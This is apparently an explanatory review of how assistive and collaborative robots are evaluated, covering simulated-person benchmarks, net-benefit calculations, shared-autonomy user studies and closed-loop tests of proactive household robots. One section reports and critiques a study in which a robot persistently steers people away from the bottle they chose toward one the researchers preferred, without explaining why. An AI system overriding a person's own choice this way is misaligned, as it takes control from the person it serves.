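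Their robot, like that of Qin and colleagues, learns to predict the person. It compresses the last few steps into four numbers. A network uses these numbers to predict the person's next action, and the robot uses them to choose its own. When the robot was not trained to predict, its score with new people went from 0.48 to 0.50 in the simplest version of the itch task and from 0.49 to 0.45 in the next. In a simpler reaching task, it fell from 0.38 to 0.30. Prediction helped in some settings but had little effect in others, which is a reason for caution about the 9-point gain in feeding.

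The people He and colleagues held out for testing differed in where they itched, but not in how they liked to be touched. In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) tested robots with people whose preferences were new to the robots. For each of five care tasks, they created 630 simulated people with different disabilities and different preferences about force, speed and repeated contact. They trained a robot with 5 of them and tested it with the other 625.

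The test was deliberately hard, because the five were those who cared most about speed. The robots did significantly worse with new people, and almost the whole loss came from the preference part of the reward. According to the benchmark's description, the robots received each person's preferences as an input, so they didn't have to infer them. They failed because they had not learned how to act on unfamiliar preferences. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers trained with more people or chose them at random. Hinckeldey and colleagues also found that some simulated people did well only with the robot they had trained with.

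None of these experiments involved a real user. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) had eight people interact with the original Assistive Gym robots in virtual reality and found "significant, unexpected shortcomings" in policies that had worked with simulated people.

### What a stronger test would include

The easiest check needs no new training. The recorded attempts include spills and forces, so anyone with the data can rescore them using another person's weights. If the robot that trained with person 1 has learned what that person values, it should do better under person 1's weights than the robots that trained with the other three people. If all four robots score about the same, they have learned to be generally careful. The researchers could also print the estimated weights next to the true ones.

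Two more robots, both with the anticipation module, would answer most of the questions the ablation leaves open. One would use fixed, equal penalties, and any lead the complete system had over it would be the benefit of inferring an individual's weights. The other would use the true weights, to show how much the complete system still loses by having to estimate them.

The simulated people should train separately and then stop learning. Some should appear only in the final test, with combinations of weights that the robot has never encountered. The robot should have a few attempts to adapt to each of them, and the researchers should report its score after each attempt, because the person being helped experiences the early attempts too. It would also help to include people who do not cooperate, such as someone who keeps turning away or can't move towards the spoon.

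The results should report the number of spilled pieces, the peak force in newtons and the time to each bite separately for each simulated person. These numbers mean the same thing whatever the person's weights are. They would also show whether the gentler robot was slower.

Finally, each robot should train several times from different random starts. Hinckeldey and colleagues used 16 starts and reported confidence intervals. At 12 hours a run, 16 runs for each of four feeding robots would take 32 days on one graphics card of the type Qin and colleagues used. The simulator in *Assistax* trains a basic feeding robot in about 20 minutes, so the same 64 runs would take less than a day. But it scores the tilt of the spoon instead of loose pieces of food, so a study of spills would still need the slower simulator.

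## Measuring whether the robot helps

Researchers can compute how well off a simulated person is because they wrote that person's reward function. With a real person, they have to measure several proxies, each of which leaves something out.

| Measure | Usual source | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of attempts that reach the goal in time | How unpleasant the attempt was, and whether the goal was the person's own |
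| Completion time | A clock | Who did the work, and whether the person was in a hurry |
| Effort | Time spent giving input, workload questionnaires | The strain of watching a robot and waiting to step in |
| Idle time | Share of the task that each partner spends waiting | Whether the person was glad of the rest |
| Satisfaction and trust | Ratings after the task | Benefits and harms that the person didn't notice |
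| Net benefit | Comparison with the person managing without the robot | Anything the evaluator left out of the values and costs |

In the running example, the two approaches to the mouth have the same success rate if both deliver the food. Completion time favours the fast approach for everyone, including person B, who is better off with the slow one. Idle time is a factory measure and suits a meal badly, because the robot should wait while someone chews. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, for example, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) aim to shorten the robot's cycle time, which is a sensible target for packing boxes but doesn't measure the effect on the person beside the robot.

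### Better off than without the robot

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, define a robot's benefit by comparing two sequences of events. In $\xi$, the person has the robot. In $\xi'$, the same person acts alone. $V$ is the total value of the goals that get done, and $C$ is the total cost of everyone's actions, including physical effort. The net benefit is

$$\Delta V - \Delta C, \qquad \Delta V = V(\xi) - V(\xi'), \qquad \Delta C = C(\xi) - C(\xi').$$

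The robot's own costs, such as wear and battery charge, are usually small enough to ignore. A robot can lower $C$ by doing something the person would have done anyway. It can raise $V$ by doing something that otherwise would not have been done, or by freeing time that the person spends on another goal. A mistake that the person has to correct raises $C$.

Suppose someone makes ten trips across the kitchen to lay the table for breakfast, and each trip costs 1 point of effort. (These numbers are invented.) A robot watches the routine and tries to make the trips first. Each right guess saves the person 1 point. After a wrong guess, the person still has to make the trip, and also has to find whatever the robot moved and put it back, which costs 3 points more. If 7 of the robot's 10 guesses are right, then

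$$\Delta C = 3 \times 3 - 7 \times 1 = 2, \qquad \Delta V = 0, \qquad \Delta V - \Delta C = -2.$$

This robot is right 70% of the time, and the person would be better off without it. Each mistake causes three times as much trouble as the robot saves when it is right, so it has to be right more than 75% of the time to be worth having. But if the person uses the spare minutes to water the plants, and values that at 4 points more than the effort it takes, $\Delta V$ is 4 and the net benefit rises from −2 to +2. An evaluator who counted only trips would miss this gain.

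A robot should also be compared with the person's realistic alternative. For someone who cannot lift a fork, that is usually a caregiver. Comparing a feeding robot with the person acting alone, and so not eating, would make almost any robot seem enormously beneficial. The Minecraft study included both comparisons, by having people build alone and with a human expert.

### What prediction saved in early studies

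In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) had the same people work close to a robot that planned its movements around theirs and to one that always took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot, people finished the task 5.57% faster, and the person and robot moved at the same time 19.9% more. The robot's idle time fell by 17.3%, but the person's fell by only 2.96%. People also felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot, which kept 15.1% further away from them. When a robot is feeding someone, that may matter more than the time saved.

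Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested the effect of predicting a person's goal. They analysed the results of 196 people who took part online. Each participant moved a cartoon figure around a screen by clicking on tasks, while a cartoon robot moved around the same screen. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone, and others needed both at once. Everyone worked with three robots:

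- The *fixed* robot made one plan at the start and changed it only when the plan became impossible.
- The *reactive* robot made a new plan each time the person finished a task.
- The *predictive* robot made a new plan while the person was still on the way.

For half of the participants, the predictive robot received the person's choice as soon as they clicked. For the other half, it inferred the choice from the figure's movement, using Bayes' rule and a model of noisily rational choice. Its best guess was wrong about 27% of the time.

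| Comparison | Time saved per round | Rise in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive over fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive with inference over reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Predictive with perfect knowledge over reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

A robot that guessed wrong more than a quarter of the time still kept about two thirds of the time saving. Its mistakes did little harm because it updated its guess at every step and could turn round. By contrast, when the kitchen robot in the breakfast example makes a mistake, it leaves an object in the wrong place, where the person finds it later. The harm from a given error rate therefore depends on the task.

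The study's clock stopped whenever people were choosing their next task, so the times leave out any thinking about what the robot was going to do. The amount of work the robot did was also a poor guide to how much it helped. Over the whole experiment, the robot that had to infer the person's choice completed 1.7 more of the one-person tasks than the robot with perfect knowledge, yet its teams were 0.34 seconds slower per round. Liu and colleagues suspect that it went off to do other tasks when it guessed wrong.

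The times in seconds don't carry over to other work. The researchers picked layouts where they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently. They also had the computer draw a curved path for the person's figure to make inference harder.

### Less steering in the same time

Newer studies of shared autonomy show why timing the task is not enough. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into arm movements. Such models are good at moving towards the right object but bad at the moment of contact. The person therefore says what they want, and the model moves the arm most of the way. A second network monitors the camera on the robot's wrist. When it detects that the gripper is close to something, and the model is about to open or close the gripper,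 the system hands over to the person. The person then steers with a joystick, and the system combines their command with the movements that are likely according to the model.

Seventeen able-bodied beginners used the system to rearrange a table to match a photograph. They had to open a drawer, put a toy grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and put a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups. They had seven minutes for each attempt.

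| Method | Average time | Share of the five jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 305.9 s | 96.3% |
| Assistron | 324.5 s | 91.3% |
| Model with spoken instructions only | Ran out of time | 13.7% |

Assistron did slightly worse than a plain joystick on success and time, but it took less effort to use. People gave input for only 56.5% of the time (41.7% by joystick and 14.8% by voice), or about 183 seconds per attempt, 135 of them on the joystick. If people steered throughout the joystick-only attempts, Assistron cut their total input by about 40% and their steering by about 56%. The paper's claim that it halves active control time is therefore right for steering but somewhat overstated if talking also counts.

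Participants reported much less mental and physical effort with Assistron than with the joystick. They also rated it as quicker, although it took 19 seconds longer, so ratings of speed cannot replace measured times. They trusted it less, and the researchers think participants also felt less in control.

Song and colleagues report that people who were slower with the joystick saved more time with Assistron, with a correlation of 0.76. This is weak evidence that Assistron helps slower users more, which would be good news for people with motor impairments. Someone who has an unlucky joystick attempt looks both slow and greatly improved. The correlation would be 0.71 even if the times with the two methods were unrelated and varied equally.

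*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 12 participants. A language model keeps proposing goals that make sense in the scene, such as opening the oven, so the robot needs no fixed list. The direction of the person's joystick movements raises or lowers the probability of each goal. The robot updates these probabilities with a *particle filter*, a version of Bayes' rule that works with a limited set of guesses and keeps replacing them. When one goal's probability passes 80%, the robot starts to help, but its command gets only 10% of the weight, so the person can always overrule it.

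Task success and total time were about the same as with a plain joystick, but people spent less of that time steering. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred this robot to the three alternatives, and the other preferred the plain joystick. One alternative, CASPER, takes over a whole step once it has settled on a goal. It often settled on the wrong one, and people lost time overriding it. Participants complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." Wrong guesses did less harm in the preferred system, probably partly because it gives the robot's command a low weight.

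On tasks that none of the systems had prepared for, the preferred robot wrote new skills and refined them from the person's corrections. Its success rate reached 100% by the third attempt, compared with about 67% for SAPS, a system built on a vision-language-action model. But people repeated these tasks only with the preferred robot, so some of the improvement may come from their own practice.

A person whose hand is off the joystick may still be watching the arm closely in case it drops something, so time without input isn't necessarily rest. Workload questionnaires should pick up some of this strain, but they can miss the effect of mistakes. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* reports that people usually recovered from a wearable robot's grasping errors. Their completion times and reported workload did not change significantly, but their trust in the robot fell. Their average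 trust had earlier risen from 69% to 86% when they first used the device, so ratings from people who have only seen or imagined a robot are also unreliable.

### Guiding people to a "better" goal

In all of these studies, the robot tried to help with whatever goal the person had. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) tested a robot that sometimes tries to change the person's goal. Fifty-one people used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted the arm to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice, worth 11 points against 10. They had in mind situations where the person's bottle is too heavy, or where the arm would knock one bottle over while reaching for the other.

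Each participant worked with one of three robots. The first always went for the 11-point bottle and ignored the joystick. The second worked out which bottle the person wanted and helped them get it. The third tried to guide the person. It estimated their *adaptability* $\alpha$, the probability that they would switch to the bottle the robot seemed to be heading for:

$$P(\text{person's next goal}) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{the robot's apparent goal} \\ 1 - \alpha & \text{the person's current goal.} \end{cases}$$

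The guiding robot kept heading for the 11-point bottle as long as the person seemed likely to switch. If they kept pushing the other way, its estimate of $\alpha$ fell and it went along with them. Each step of disagreement subtracted 0.32 points from its reward, so a little more than three steps cancelled out the extra point for the better bottle. The researchers chose this penalty, and it largely determined how long the robot would keep resisting.

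Of the 16 people with the guiding robot, 12 went for the 11-point bottle in at least one of three trials, and 9 did so in the last trial. Of the 17 people with the robot that followed their preference, 15 took their preferred bottle every time. The guiding robot therefore scored significantly higher than the following one. The robot that ignored people scored highest of all, but people trusted it significantly less than the guiding robot, whose trust rating was 3.94 out of 5. Trust in the guiding and following robots did not differ significantly, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

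Whether the guiding robot helped people depends on whether the points match what they valued. The researchers set the points, deliberately made each person's preferred bottle the worse one, and gave the preference itself no value. If having their own choice of bottle was worth an extra 2 points to someone, following their preference would be worth 12 points and guiding them would be worth 11, so they would lose a point each time the study recorded a success.

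A robot that serves the person's values can have good reason to disagree with them about facts. For example, it may have measured that a grasp is about to slip, which the person can't see from a wheelchair. If the person would mind the spill, avoiding that grasp serves their own values, and a correct utility model would assign it higher utility even without points from an experimenter. The robot could also tell them that the bottle may slip and let them decide. The researchers gave participants no such explanation and told them only that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs.

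Trust ratings cannot distinguish these cases, since people rated a robot that had led them to give up their choice about as highly as one that had obeyed them. The robot's records cannot distinguish them either. If the robot learns from someone who gave way, the data will favour guiding that person even more strongly next time.

In simulation, some users who never adapted still ended up with the bottle the robot preferred. They had begun by pushing straight ahead, which was consistent with reaching for either bottle. By the time the robot inferred that they would not switch, its arm was so close to its preferred bottle that it carried on.

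### Why recordings mislead

Studies with people are slow and expensive, particularly for a robot that has to learn someone's habits over weeks. Researchers who build robots that help without being asked therefore often test them on recordings. The software sees a recorded day up to some moment and predicts what the person will do next, and the score depends on how often it is right. A common score is

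$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

The breakfast robot made 7 right guesses and 3 wrong ones, and missed 3 of the person's 10 trips. The person was better off without the robot, even though its $F_1$ of 14/20 = 0.7 would be respectable on a recording.

*Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub, 2026) presents a system that predicts a person's next activity and the next object they will use. It scores 0.73 on HOMER+, a set of simulated household routines, compared with 0.74 for an earlier system called SLaTe-PRO. To make the test more realistic, the researchers added objects that people, pets and toddlers had moved, but none that a robot had moved.

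Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, tested a desk robot that brings cereal and milk and clears up afterwards. They labelled every frame of recorded routines with the help the robot should give, if any. They also measured how late the robot's prediction came, which an ordinary accuracy score ignores. Over five days of learning the routine, the delay fell from about 5 seconds to about 1. Timing matters because milk doesn't help if it arrives after the person has stood up to get it. But recordings can't show how the person would react if the milk came too early.

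In a real home, the robot's actions change what happens next. If it puts a cup in the wrong cupboard, the cup stays there. The robot then faces a kitchen unlike the ones it learned from, and its mistakes build up, as those of the imitation models did in Minecraft. When the robot is tested on a recording, the next frame shows the cup in its usual place whatever the robot chose, so the mistake counts only once.

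A recording made without the robot also leaves out how people respond to good help and to the way the robot moves. Someone who finds the table already laid can go and do something else, but the person in the recording goes on laying it. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that a person who works with a robot watches its motion, draws conclusions from it and tries to coordinate.

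### A simulated person who reacts

Patel and Chernova built a closed-loop test to measure how much difference this makes. They played out several weeks of HOMER+ routines for three simulated households in a simulator. The robot could move objects at any time. The simulated person followed the recorded routine, skipping any action the robot had already done and fetching objects from wherever the robot had left them.

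They used two versions of the person. The *scripted* person responded to the robot only by picking objects up from wherever it had left them. If the robot left the cereal bowl on the counter, the scripted person picked it up there at the usual time and carried it to the table. The *adaptive* person was a language model, GPT-4o mini, which received the day's events so far and the person's plans for the next two hours. It chose whether to accept each unexpected move, undo it, or take the object to where the person needed it.

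The researchers compared each day with the routine the person would have followed alone. They reported two numbers as percentages of the actions in that routine. *Net actions saved* is the number of actions the person could skip, minus the extra actions they took to undo the robot's mistakes. *Perturbed actions* are those the person still had to do, but with the object in an unexpected place.

They tested SLaTe-PRO and a newer system, STREAK, which keeps learning as a household's habits change. They also tested a plain language model and their own method, GAP. An "oracle" that knew the recorded routine in advance served as an upper limit.

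| Robot | Adaptive person: net saved | Adaptive person: perturbed | Scripted person: net saved | Scripted person: perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Plain language model | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

With the adaptive person, two of the robots made far more work than they saved. With STREAK, the person took about 260 actions for every 100 they would have taken alone, even after the researchers had limited STREAK to two moves per time step because its behaviour was otherwise unmanageable. STREAK also has one of the lowest figures for perturbed actions, so that measure alone would make it look successful.

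STREAK's $F_1$ fell from 0.677 on recordings to 0.002 with the adaptive person and 0.296 with the scripted one. SLaTe-PRO's fell from 0.634 to 0.216 and 0.264, respectively. Some of this drop would occur even if people did not adapt, because a robot cannot get ahead of a person who moves several objects in the same time step. This limited even the oracle to 0.617 and 0.651 in the closed loop. Scores on recordings and in the closed loop are therefore not directly comparable, though this can't explain STREAK's score of 0.002.

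The main cause was a feedback loop. Every five days, each robot retrained on everything that had happened so far, including its own mistakes and the person's corrections. When the researchers left the moves that the scripted person rejected out of the training data, net actions saved fell by 14.3 percentage points and perturbed actions rose by 19.1. The researchers think this happened because the filtered data looked even less like the homes the robot was working in.

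GAP did better because it separates what the person is trying to do from how they do it. A language model groups past actions into goals, such as a cereal breakfast, and the software learns the usual steps and timing for each. During the day, GAP infers the current goal and predicts the next one. It moves an object only if it is confident enough, the time is right and any earlier steps with that object are done. It also tracks which moves the person accepts and doesn't repeat one they have just rejected. With the adaptive person, 62% of its moves for the current goal were right, compared with 53% of its moves for a goal the person had not started yet. If a wrong move adds as much work as a right move saves, 53% is barely enough to be useful.

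The table alone doesn't show whether GAP has a positive net benefit, because that depends on how much a perturbed action costs. Let $w$ be the extra cost, measured in ordinary actions. With the adaptive person, GAP's benefit per 100 routine actions is

$$17.7 - 11.7\,w,$$

which is positive only if $w$ is below about 1.5. In the breakfast example $w$ was 3, and at that cost GAP would leave the adaptive person worse off and would roughly break even with the scripted one. STREAK would help the scripted person only if $w$ were below 0.42. Patel and Chernova report the two numbers separately because $w$ varies between people and tasks. Someone who walks with difficulty, or who has trouble remembering where things are, will have a high $w$, and such a person is also especially likely to be offered a robot.

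The results depend heavily on how the simulated person behaves. STREAK saved 20.3% of actions with the scripted person and lost 159.9% with the language model. The scripted person never undid anything, so a net loss was impossible with that version. A real person might tolerate a bowl in the wrong place more readily than a language model does. They would also tell the robot to stop, or switch it off, long before it more than doubled their work, but the simulated person could do neither. The simulated person's goals also stayed almost the same whatever the robot did, so $\Delta V$ was close to zero and the test could not measure the benefit of freeing someone's time. The finding that GAP beat the other methods with both versions is more reliable than any single percentage, although the same researchers designed GAP and the test. They say that the language model's reactions need to be checked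 in studies with real users.

### The same comparison with a real person

In a real home, an evaluator cannot observe what the person would have done that day without the robot. The nearest substitute is to choose at random which days or meals include the robot, and to continue long enough for the novelty to wear off. The evaluator can log the same things in both conditions and convert them into points using the person's own weights.

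Suppose a caregiver takes 10 seconds per bite and causes a hard contact on 2% of bites. (These numbers are also invented.) With person A's penalty of 10 points per contact, the caregiver scores −10.2 per bite and the robot's fast approach scores −7. With B's penalty of 40 points per contact, the caregiver scores −10.8 and the robot's slow approach scores −10. The robot is better for both, by 3.2 points per bite for A and 0.8 for B.

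Over a meal of 30 bites, B gains 24 points, counting only seconds and contacts. If B enjoys the caregiver's company at dinner and values it at more than 24 points, the robot makes B worse off even though it does better on everything the evaluator logged. If B would rather eat without the caregiver there, the benefit is larger than 24. The evaluator has to ask B whether they want the caregiver's company.
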